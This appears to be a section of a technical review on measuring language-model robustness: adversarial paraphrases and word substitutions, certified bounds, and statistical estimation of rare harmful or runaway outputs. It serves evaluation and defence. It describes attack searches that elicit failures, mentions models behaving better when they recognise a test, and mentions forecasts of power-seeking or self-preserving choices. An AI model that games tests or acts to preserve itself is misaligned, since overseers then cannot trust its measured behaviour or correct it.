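Yu and colleagues went beyond sampling paraphrases by training a model to write ones that cause wrong answers. They first rewarded the model for keeping the meaning and varying the wording, then added a reward whenever a small question-answering model got the paraphrased question wrong. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and a wrong answer counted as a failure only if it did.

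On TruthfulQA questions, training the paraphrasing model raised Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate after one paraphrase from 34.0% to 55.1%. The share of paraphrases that DeepSeek-V3 accepted also rose, from 64.7% to 87.5%. If those shares also hold for the questions Llama had answered correctly, the failure rate per accepted paraphrase rose only from about 53% to 63%, and more than half of the trained model's advantage in finding failures came from writing acceptable paraphrases more often.

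Using the same judge for training and testing is also risky. A model that is rewarded for satisfying DeepSeek-V3 may learn which changes of meaning DeepSeek-V3 fails to detect, and the test would then wrongly count those changes as failures of the model under test. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors may affect their results.

### Does the scoring exaggerate sensitivity?

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score the answers. A program that checks for "B" may mark a correct answer wrong if the model writes out the text of option B instead. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 wordings of the instructions.

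On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 wordings when scoring used only the probability the model gave to each option. The standard deviation fell from 28 points to half a point when a language model graded the full answers for correctness instead. The ranking of four open models also became much more consistent across wordings.

Average accuracy can be stable even when the answers to individual questions change from right to wrong. Hua and colleagues had people grade answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 wordings. For 73% of the questions the verdict was the same every time, which they describe as high agreement. The answers to the other 27% were right under at least one wording and wrong under at least one other. This variation hardly matters when comparing averages, but it matters a great deal when assessing worst-case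 performance.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) paraphrased the questions themselves and found the same combination of stable averages and unstable answers. It tested 13 models, none newer than GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, and graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points. For example, a small Qwen 3 model got 16.9% of TruthfulQA questions right in the original wording, and "correct" was also its most common grade across wordings for 16.9% of questions. Yet the most common grade differed from the original one on 23% of questions, including some that changed between a wrong answer and no answer.

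Stronger models were more consistent, but their results still differed between wordings of some problems. GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems right in the original wording and 89.7% on average across wordings, but its results differed between wordings on 15% of the problems.

Faghih and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording. This equals one minus the error rate when each question is asked in its worst wording from the pool, and it can be far below ordinary accuracy. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B answered 21.2% of individual paraphrases correctly but got every accepted paraphrase right for only 6.1% of questions. After training on difficult paraphrases, the figures rose to 26.4% and 16.9%. The second figure also rose when other models wrote the paraphrases, so Qwen3-8B had not just adapted to one paraphraser's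 style.

A larger pool of paraphrases is more likely to contain an invalid one, just as it is more likely to contain a failure. Faghih and colleagues used two automatic checks, and people agreed that the questions meant the same thing in 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the benchmark. A pool of ten has an 18% chance of containing at least one invalid paraphrase if 2% of paraphrases are invalid, and a 57% chance if 8% are. A tester should therefore have someone read the paraphrase that produced each recorded failure, which takes much less time than reading the whole pool.

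### Changing a text word by word

Researchers have studied automatic search most on text classifiers, where the search usually replaces words with synonyms. TextFooler, a widely used program from 2019, ranks the words of a text by their influence on the model's answer and changes the most influential ones first.

Suppose that a sentiment classifier gives "A charming and funny film" a 92% probability of being positive. These invented figures show how the search proceeds:

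| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| A charming and funny film | 92% |
| The same without "charming" | 61% |
| The same without "funny" | 74% |
| The same without "film" | 90% |
| A pleasant and funny film | 68% |
| A pleasant and amusing film | 44% |

Removing "charming" lowers the probability most, so the program starts there. It looks up words with similar meanings and discards any that fail its automatic checks, such as whether the new sentence is similar enough to the old one. It then tries the rest. None of them changes the prediction, so the program keeps the one that lowers the probability most, "pleasant", and moves on to "funny". Replacing "funny" with "amusing" brings the probability below 50%, which changes the prediction to negative, and the search stops.

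A greedy search takes the best option at each step and never goes back. It is fast, but it may miss a failure that depends on a different first choice. A genetic search keeps many altered versions of the text and repeatedly changes and combines them. It tries more combinations but needs many more runs of the model.

### When does an attack count as a success?

The attack success rate is the share of correctly answered examples for which the search finds an edit that makes the model wrong. If the model's ordinary accuracy is *A* and the success rate is *s*, its accuracy under search is

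$$A_{\text{search}} = A\,(1-s)$$

A model with 90% accuracy and an 80% attack success rate has 18% accuracy under search. This holds only if the gold label is still correct after the edit.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) showed that published attacks often break this condition. In one of its examples, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The model's answer changed from positive to negative, which is reasonable for the edited text.

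They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether edits kept the meaning, with 4 standing for "agree". They then tightened TextFooler's similarity checks until edits averaged about 4, added a grammar checker, and attacked BERT again:

| Dataset | Rating, original checks | Rating, strict checks | Success, original checks | Success, strict checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
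| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The strict results aren't the true success rates either. The raters judged meaning rather than labels, and an edit can change what a review means without changing whether it is positive. Strict checks may also reject some harmless edits. People have to label the edited texts to find out how many successes are real. If a success is invalid, the tester should resume the search on that example, because a valid edit may still exist.

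Morris and colleagues also measured the effects of the search method and the checks separately. With the original checks, a genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of the single-sentence reviews and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%. With the strict checks, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%, although the genetic search ran the model about 160 times as often. Changing the checks therefore shifted the success rate by about 80 points, compared with one to four points for changing the search. A higher published success rate may only mean that the attack allowed worse edits.

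The problem starts with the lists of substitutes. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examined four common ways of making these lists and found that a large fraction of the substitutes were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. This is partly because methods based on WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms, ignore which sense of a word the text uses. For example, they could replace "bank" in a sentence about a savings account with a synonym for a river bank.

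### What a certificate covers

A search that finds no failures may mean that the model is robust or that the search was too weak. If the set of allowed variants is small, the tester can find out which by trying them all. A ten-word sentence with five substitutes for each word has only 50 variants with one word changed, and 1,175 with one or two changed.

If every word can change at once, each position has six options and the number of variants is

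$$6^{10} = 60{,}466{,}176$$

including the original. Longer texts are far beyond reach. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, calculated that half of the IMDb reviews had at least 10³¹ variants under their rules.

Building a model that treats all synonyms as the same word doesn't avoid the problem, because small differences in meaning add up along a chain of synonyms. When Jia and colleagues linked synonyms in this way, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

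A certificate is a proof that no allowed variant of an input changes the model's answer. Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each number the model computes with lower and upper limits that hold for every allowed variant.

### Interval bound propagation, step by step

Suppose a model represents each word with two numbers, and one position in a text can hold either "good" or "fine". The model multiplies the first number by two, subtracts the second, replaces any negative result with zero, and then subtracts 0.5. A final score above zero means "positive".

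| Step | "good" | "fine" | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 2 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Second number | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Twice the first minus the second | 3 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Replace negative results with zero | 3 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Subtract 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 |

The method starts by taking the lowest and highest value of each number among the allowed words. It then works out how low and how high the result of each later step could be. For a weighted sum with weights *aⱼ* and a constant *b*, where each input lies between ℓⱼ and *uⱼ*, the upper limit is

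$$u = \sum_{a_j>0} a_j u_j + \sum_{a_j<0} a_j \ell_j + b$$

The lower limit uses the opposite ends of the intervals. In the example, the lowest possible sum is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. For a function that never decreases, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, the method applies the function to both limits. To multiply two uncertain numbers, it multiplies their limits in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results.

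The final score in the example is always at least 0.5, so the answer is "positive" whichever word appears. With more words, the method calculates an interval for each position and combines them. The amount of computation depends on the size of the model and the length of the text, not on the number of possible word combinations.

Intervals can also be too wide. The lower limit of 1 in the third row combines the first number of "fine" with the second number of "good", although no single word has both. If the last step subtracted 1.5 instead of 0.5, the real scores would be 1.5 and 0.5, both positive, but the interval would run from −0.5 to 2.5. The method would then give no certificate, even though the model is right for both words. In a deep model, this extra width builds up from layer to layer.

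Jia and colleagues dealt with this by adding the worst loss that the intervals allowed to the usual training objective. They started with small intervals and gradually widened them. The models also learned to place similar words close enough together for a tight interval to contain them.

### A bound from each side

Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right and for which the proof succeeds. Accuracy under search is too high if the search misses failures, and certified accuracy is too low if the intervals are too loose. The true accuracy on the worst variants lies between them:

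$$A_{\text{certified}} \;\le\; A_{\text{worst variant}} \;\le\; A_{\text{search}}$$

Jia and colleagues measured both bounds. They used a genetic algorithm to search for failures. The IMDb results below are for a small convolutional network, which reads short runs of words, and the SNLI results are for a model that ignores word order.

| Training method | IMDb, certified | IMDb, under search | SNLI, certified | SNLI, under search |
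|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% | 2.3% | 40.5% |
| Random variants added | 0.3% | 35.2% | 7.7% | 68.5% |
| Training with intervals | 74.2% | 75.0% | 72.7% | 75.0% |

After training with intervals, the true value for the 1,000 IMDb reviews in the test lies in a range less than one percentage point wide. The uncertainty from sampling reviews is larger, at about 2.7 points either way.

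For the other training methods, the bounds are often too far apart to be useful. The true worst-variant accuracy of the SNLI model trained on random variants could be anywhere from 8% to 68%. The search may have missed most of the failures, or the intervals may be so loose that the proof fails on examples where the model is safe. SNLI hypotheses are short, so trying every combination would often reveal the true figure.

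The models whose worst case is known most precisely are less accurate on unedited text. When Jia and colleagues trained with intervals, accuracy fell from 89% to 81% on IMDb and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. Certificates are quick to compute, however. Checking 1,000 reviews took five seconds, whereas the genetic search took more than three hours.

### Larger models and randomised smoothing

IBP works best on shallow models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for IBP on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

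Randomised smoothing makes many copies of a text with random changes, runs the model on each copy and takes the most common answer, so it doesn't need to calculate what happens inside the model. An admissible edit to the original text changes how likely each random copy is. If the edit can shift at most 25% of the total probability, and 80% of the copies give the answer "positive", then at least 55% will still give that answer after the edit, and it will remain the most common one.

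The tester estimates the 80% from a sample, so the certificate holds with high probability, not certainty. It also applies only to the vote, not to the model's answer on a single text. The random changes can make the texts harder to classify. In the same paper's comparison, a method called SAFER lowered accuracy on unedited text from 96% to 82% while adding some robustness. The paper's own method certified 76.5% of IMDb reviews and 90.6% of Yelp reviews.

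Smoothing needs only the model's answers, so a developer could in principle use it on a large language model that sorts text into fixed categories, though each decision would take many runs. Free-form answers are harder to certify because the developer also needs a reliable way to decide which answers count as the same in the vote. The results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 above come from searches without certificates, so they show only that worst-case accuracy is no higher than the tests found.

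### Why the admissible sets are so narrow

A proof needs an exact description of every text it covers, and nobody has one for "all texts with the same meaning", so researchers use lists of substitute words instead. Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight similar words for each original word, but no insertions, deletions or rewritten sentences. Longer lists would widen the intervals and make proofs fail more often.

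Even these narrow sets may contain edits that change the right answer. The word lists came from an earlier genetic attack. In Morris and colleagues' study, that attack's edits scored only 2.70 out of 5 for preserving meaning. Jia and colleagues tightened the rules so that a word could not drift from its original meaning through several replacements, but some invalid edits may remain.

Invalid edits can make the upper bound wrong, but not the lower bound. If the model gives the original answer for every variant on the list, it also does so for all the valid ones, so certified accuracy remains a lower bound, although invalid variants make a certificate harder to obtain. But a failure found by the search may be on an invalid variant, so accuracy under search may no longer be an upper bound for the valid ones. People therefore need to check the failures that a search finds.

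Each certificate also applies to only one starting text. Certifying 74.2% of a sample of IMDb reviews therefore bounds the worst-variant risk for similar reviews, but not for tweets or text that an attacker writes from scratch.

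## Estimating how often rare failures occur

A search can show that a model fails on some input, but not how often it will fail in use. If a model answers millions of requests a day, a failure too rare to appear in an ordinary test can still happen daily. Testers can estimate the rate of such failures, but counting the failures in a test is rarely enough to do so.

### What a clean result rules out

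Suppose a model's true failure rate is *r* and a tester runs *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that doesn't fail in 1,000 trials could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in ten million uses. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

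The bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. Finding no failures in 1,000 customer questions does not limit the failure rate on questions from someone trying to break the model. The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, so 1,000 cases from one template provide far less evidence than 1,000 separate requests.

A test that finds no failures can't show whether a change made a model safer, either. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write a more secure line of code for checking secret tokens. In 2,000 runs each, the original and retrained models typically produced no insecure code, so the upper limit on each model's failure rate was 0.15%. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that the retrained model failed less often.

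### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Each input *x* therefore has some probability *r(x)* that the answer is a failure. The overall failure rate is the average of *r(x)* over all inputs, and models with very different values of *r(x)* can have the same average.

One model might always fail on one input in 1,000 and never on the rest, while another has a 0.1% chance of failing each time it answers any input. Most benchmarks sample one answer per input, which gives both models an expected failure rate of 0.1%. But if a user sends one randomly chosen input 1,000 times, the chance of at least one failure is 0.1% for the first model and 63% for the second.

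In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a test can miss by checking only one answer per request. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any of the tricks people use to get around refusals. For each request, they generated one answer by always choosing the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers at random. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

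| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes may account for some of the last column. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never produced a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Someone would need to check the flagged answers by reading them, especially for requests with only one or two.

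Rewording a request can also change its failure rate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them better at getting harmful answers. For one request, they estimated that Phi-4 would answer the original wording harmfully about one time in a million, and the worst rewording 19% of the time. A rate measured for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate for others.

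### Importance sampling

Measuring a rate of one in a million by counting takes millions of answers. Importance sampling instead draws from a distribution in which failures are common and corrects for the difference. Let *P* be the distribution of interest and *Q* the one the tester samples from. Each failure gets a weight equal to its probability under *P* divided by its probability under *Q*:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\ell(x_i), \qquad x_i \sim Q$$

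Here ℓ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. On average, the estimate equals the true rate under *P* if every failure possible under *P* is also possible under *Q*.

Suppose that one request in 10,000 contains a certain rare phrase, and that a model fails on 20% of those requests and on no others. Its failure rate is 0.002%, and a test of 1,000 ordinary requests has a 98% chance of finding nothing. The tester instead builds a test in which half of the 1,000 requests contain the phrase:

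1. Each request with the phrase has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002.
2. The model fails on about 100 of the 500 requests with the phrase.
3. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002, or 0.002%.

The standard error is about a tenth of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need more than five million requests to be as precise.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the tester has overlooked a kind of failure. Suppose the model also fails on one in 10,000 requests without the phrase, which raises the true rate to 0.012%. The test contains 500 requests without the phrase, and 95% of the time the model handles all of them correctly. The estimate is then about 0.002%, a sixth of the true rate. In the remaining 5% of tests, the model usually fails on one of these requests. That failure has a weight of about 2, so the estimate jumps to about 0.2%, roughly 17 times the true rate. The estimates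 average to the true rate over many tests, even though almost every individual estimate is far from it.

Angell and colleagues apply the method to answers instead of requests. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations, a technique called activation steering. They then sample answers from this version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and the results generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary answers per request. However, 10,000 answers are too few to check rates far below one in 10,000, so the estimate of one in a million for Phi-4 is unconfirmed. The method also requires access to the model's internal calculations.

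Reichherzer and colleagues make failures common in another way. They calculate how safety training changed the model's word probabilities, then apply the opposite change, going beyond the original model if necessary. One way they estimate the safety-trained model's failure rate is importance sampling. The other is to measure how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate is changing in the altered model and extend that trend in a straight line back to the safety-trained model.

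The straight-line estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. Importance sampling also worked well on short expressions, which fail in only one way. But on a longer programming task, the altered model's failures included none of the forms the real model produced, and the importance-sampling estimate was less than a seventieth of the true rate. On another, it was 11 times too high because a single rare failure dominated the result. The straight-line estimate was within about 30% of the true rate on both tasks, but it was off by factors of five and eight on the same tasks with a model from a different stage of training. All the tests used Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code.

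### When failures depend on the input

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate how often a model outputs a particular token (a word or part of a word) when its input is random. The models always output the most likely next token, so rare failures come only from rare inputs.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as random English words or pieces of computer code. For each combination of model and distribution, the researchers used about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary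 sampling to find most of the targets even once.

Two forms of importance sampling did best. One favours the tokens at each position that tend to push the model towards the target, and it worked best on the smaller models. The other, which worked best on the larger models, changes one token at a time and can find tokens that matter only in combination.

Another method estimates how often failures occur without searching for failing inputs. It records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 records into more than four billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the target output. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

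Wu and Hilton still consider such methods promising, because the probability of some failures is easy to estimate even when inputs that cause them are nearly impossible to find. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but we can easily estimate the code's probability by treating the outputs as random.

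The experiments are far from ordinary use. The tokens in each input are independent, unlike words in a real sentence, and the "failure" is a single token, which a developer could simply block. The smallest true probabilities are also uncertain, since a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier ones

Splitting replaces one rare event with a chain of more common ones. To reach a severity of *s*ₘ, an answer must first pass all the lower levels *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. If *S* is the answer's severity, then

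$$\Pr(S \ge s_m) = \Pr(S \ge s_1)\prod_{j=2}^{m}\Pr(S \ge s_j \mid S \ge s_{j-1})$$

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often a model writes an extremely long answer, which wastes computing time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the failure was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens:

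1. They drew 1,000 prompts at random. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens.
2. They kept those 100 prompts and made small random changes to them, accepting a change only if the answer still had at least 878 tokens, until they had a new set of 1,000. The longest tenth now had at least 1,719 tokens.
3. They repeated this from 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next set had at least 8,118.
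4. They repeated it once more from 8,118 tokens. About a third of the last set reached 20,000.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%, from 3,700 runs of the model. The same number of ordinary runs would produce only about one such answer on average. The method uses only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models.

Eshra and colleagues measured how often ten open models and two commercial ones gave very long answers, and how often the open models' answers became almost entirely repetitive. A fixed formula generated each prompt by turning random numbers into a string of 40 tokens from another model's vocabulary, so the prompts don't resemble ordinary requests. On the same distribution of prompts, the rate of very long answers ranged from 0.13% for one open model to 100% for another. GPT-5.4's rate was 1.3%, and in nearly all of those cases it used its whole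 allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no text.

The rates also depend heavily on the prompts. Nemotron Nano 9B gave very long answers to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary but only 0.9% of prompts built from a small Qwen model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading the figures as rates in ordinary use. Their method agreed with direct sampling in the only four cases they checked, but they don't claim it is accurate for events rarer than those.

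### Splitting while the model writes

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a single prompt by following many answers as the model writes them. Suppose the model has started 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and five look likely to end in failure. The method makes 50 copies from those five and keeps only 50 of the other 95. The five had a combined weight of 0.05, so each of their copies gets 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, while each of the others gets 0.95 / 50 = 0.019. The model then continues writing all 100. If ten of the copies end in failure and no other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.001, or 1%.

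The estimate is correct on average no matter how the tester groups the answers, but poor groupings make it less precise. The best results came from grouping early text by the model's internal numbers and later text by a judge's score.

In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story 13 times in about a million attempts, a rate of 0.00124%. One grouping, with 14,336 samples per run, gave an average estimate over 40 runs that was within 1% of that rate. This agreement is largely luck, because a count of 13 has a standard error of about 28%, and the estimates varied so much between runs that their average has a standard error of about 26%. A fairer measure is the number of samples needed for the same precision. This grouping needed about half as many as ordinary counting, while grouping by the judge's score alone needed more than counting did.

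The method lets a developer change the definition of failure without collecting new answers. Liu and colleagues did this by lowering the threshold for counting a story as toxic. For the broadest definition, estimates from their better groupings were within about 2% of the direct count, while the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low because its samples had concentrated on the original kind of failure.

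### Which errors cost more

An estimator can be too high, too low or exactly zero, and the choice of penalty affects which one looks best. For a true rate *r* and an estimate *r̂*, Wu and Hilton used

$$D = \frac{r}{\hat r} - \ln\frac{r}{\hat r} - 1$$

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody knows in practice.

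Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty that stays finite at zero:

$$L(r,\hat r) = \int_{r}^{\hat r}\frac{t-r}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant ε prevents an infinite penalty, and α sets the weight on underestimates relative to overestimates. The two have about equal weight when α is 1.5, and underestimates have more when α is higher. The penalty is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an estimator minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its best estimate.

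They used this penalty to compare Wu and Hilton's methods with a new one, which applies splitting to the model's internal numbers instead of its inputs. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as the recombining method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, the recombining method did better because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets because it found no input that produced them. The new method avoids that search, but it relies on a simplified description of the model's internal numbers, and this simplification sometimes made its estimates far too low.

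### Extrapolating from the largest values

A tester can also measure *r(x)* for a modest number of requests and extrapolate to the highest value among many more. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *r(x)*), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and extend the line. If one request in *n* scores at least ψₙ, the line is

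$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

where *a* and *b* come from the fit. A straight line in these terms means that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds:

| Number of requests | Highest probability of failure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
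| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues mainly tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 subjects, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both models from before safety training. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

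The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the factor-of-ten range must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, partly because most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one exact harmful sentence rather than any harmful answer. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of information. The average error in that test was a factor of about 1.5.

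They also forecast how often different instructions from a developer would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probabilities were off by an average of 5 percentage points, though a model's choices in such questions may not match what it does in longer tasks.

The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test. Extrapolating to billions of requests would require assuming that the line stays straight well beyond the range anyone has checked. A failure with a separate cause could break the pattern. If a model always failed on a phrase that appears in one request in a million, the ten highest scores among 1,000 requests would almost certainly not reflect it.

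### What the estimates assume

All these methods need a known distribution of inputs or a fixed prompt. A developer can sample past requests, but people start using a model in new ways when it improves or when someone shares a trick. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, which would help with gradual changes.

The judge that decides whether an answer is a failure also has to be more reliable than in an ordinary test. Suppose a model fails once in a million answers, and the judge catches every failure but also flags one good answer in 10,000. The measured rate will be about 100 times too high. If the judge instead misses half the failures but raises no false alarms, the measured rate will be too low by only a factor of two. When failures are rare, a person can usually check every flagged answer and remove the false alarms, but finding the failures the judge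 missed requires reading many more answers.

Finally, the model has to behave the same way in tests as in use. If it recognises tests and behaves better in them, the estimated failure rate will be too low, and a larger sample will make it more precise without correcting it. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to include any input the model might meet in use.

### What changes when an adversary chooses the inputs

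A tail-risk estimate gives the probability of failure under a stated distribution, which an adversary need not follow. It bounds the failure rate an adversary can cause only if something limits how far the adversary's inputs can depart from that distribution. If the adversary can make each input at most *k* times as common as in the tested distribution, the failure rate can rise at most *k*-fold. The same bound holds for any subpopulation that makes up at least 1/*k* of the data. With a failure rate of one in a million and a *k* of 100, the adversary can raise the rate to at most 0.01%. But an adversary who can write any prompt may choose one that ordinary users send once in a trillion requests. Sending only that prompt makes *k* a trillion, and the bound then allows a failure rate of 100%.

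The estimates are more informative about an attacker who keeps sending the same request. If each answer fails independently with probability *r(x)*, the attacker needs 1/*r(x)* attempts on average, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 offers little protection against someone who can automate the requests. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker would do even better by also trying different wordings.

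Searching for bad inputs does not depend on ordinary use, but Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too rare ever to occur in ordinary use, and may miss other failures because it covers the wrong inputs. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore needs an estimate of how often it will fail for ordinary users and a separate search for failures an attacker could find.

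## Whether success on one test predicts success on another

If all these tests approximated the same worst case, they would mostly agree about which models are robust. A model that did well on text from other sources would also do well on challenge sets and resist attacks, so a developer could run only the cheapest test. Some large studies find that one score predicts another, but they mostly compare ordinary accuracy with accuracy on new data that nobody designed to be hard.

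### Accuracy on the line

The best-known evidence comes from image classification. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) test data. For many pairs of datasets, the results fell close to a straight line, so a model's in-distribution accuracy predicted how much worse it would do on the OOD data.

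The relationship is closest to a straight line on the probit scale, written Φ⁻¹, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | New photos collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
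| ImageNet (larger photos) | New photos collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Models with very different designs fell on the same line, and changing the amount of training data or training time only moved a model along it.

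Accuracy on one test did not always predict accuracy on another. Models that recognised tumours in tissue images with 95% accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test photos, the R² between accuracy on the original photos and accuracy on the noisy ones was only 0.44. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that models with higher in-distribution accuracy can even do worse on new data if the training data are noisy and contain many features that are irrelevant to the label.

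### Why an adversary breaks the line

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple mathematical model. Each of two classes is a cloud of points in *d* dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and a spread of σ. The distribution shift multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ. It also moves the centres a distance β in opposite directions, Δ and −Δ. For a linear classifier with weights θ, the accuracy *A* before the shift determines the accuracy *A′* after it, apart from one extra term:

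$$\Phi^{-1}(A') = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The α/γ term gives the straight line and is the same for every classifier. The extra term depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the direction Δ, on a scale from −1 to 1. If that direction is random, the alignment is usually around 1/√*d*, which is tiny when there are many dimensions.

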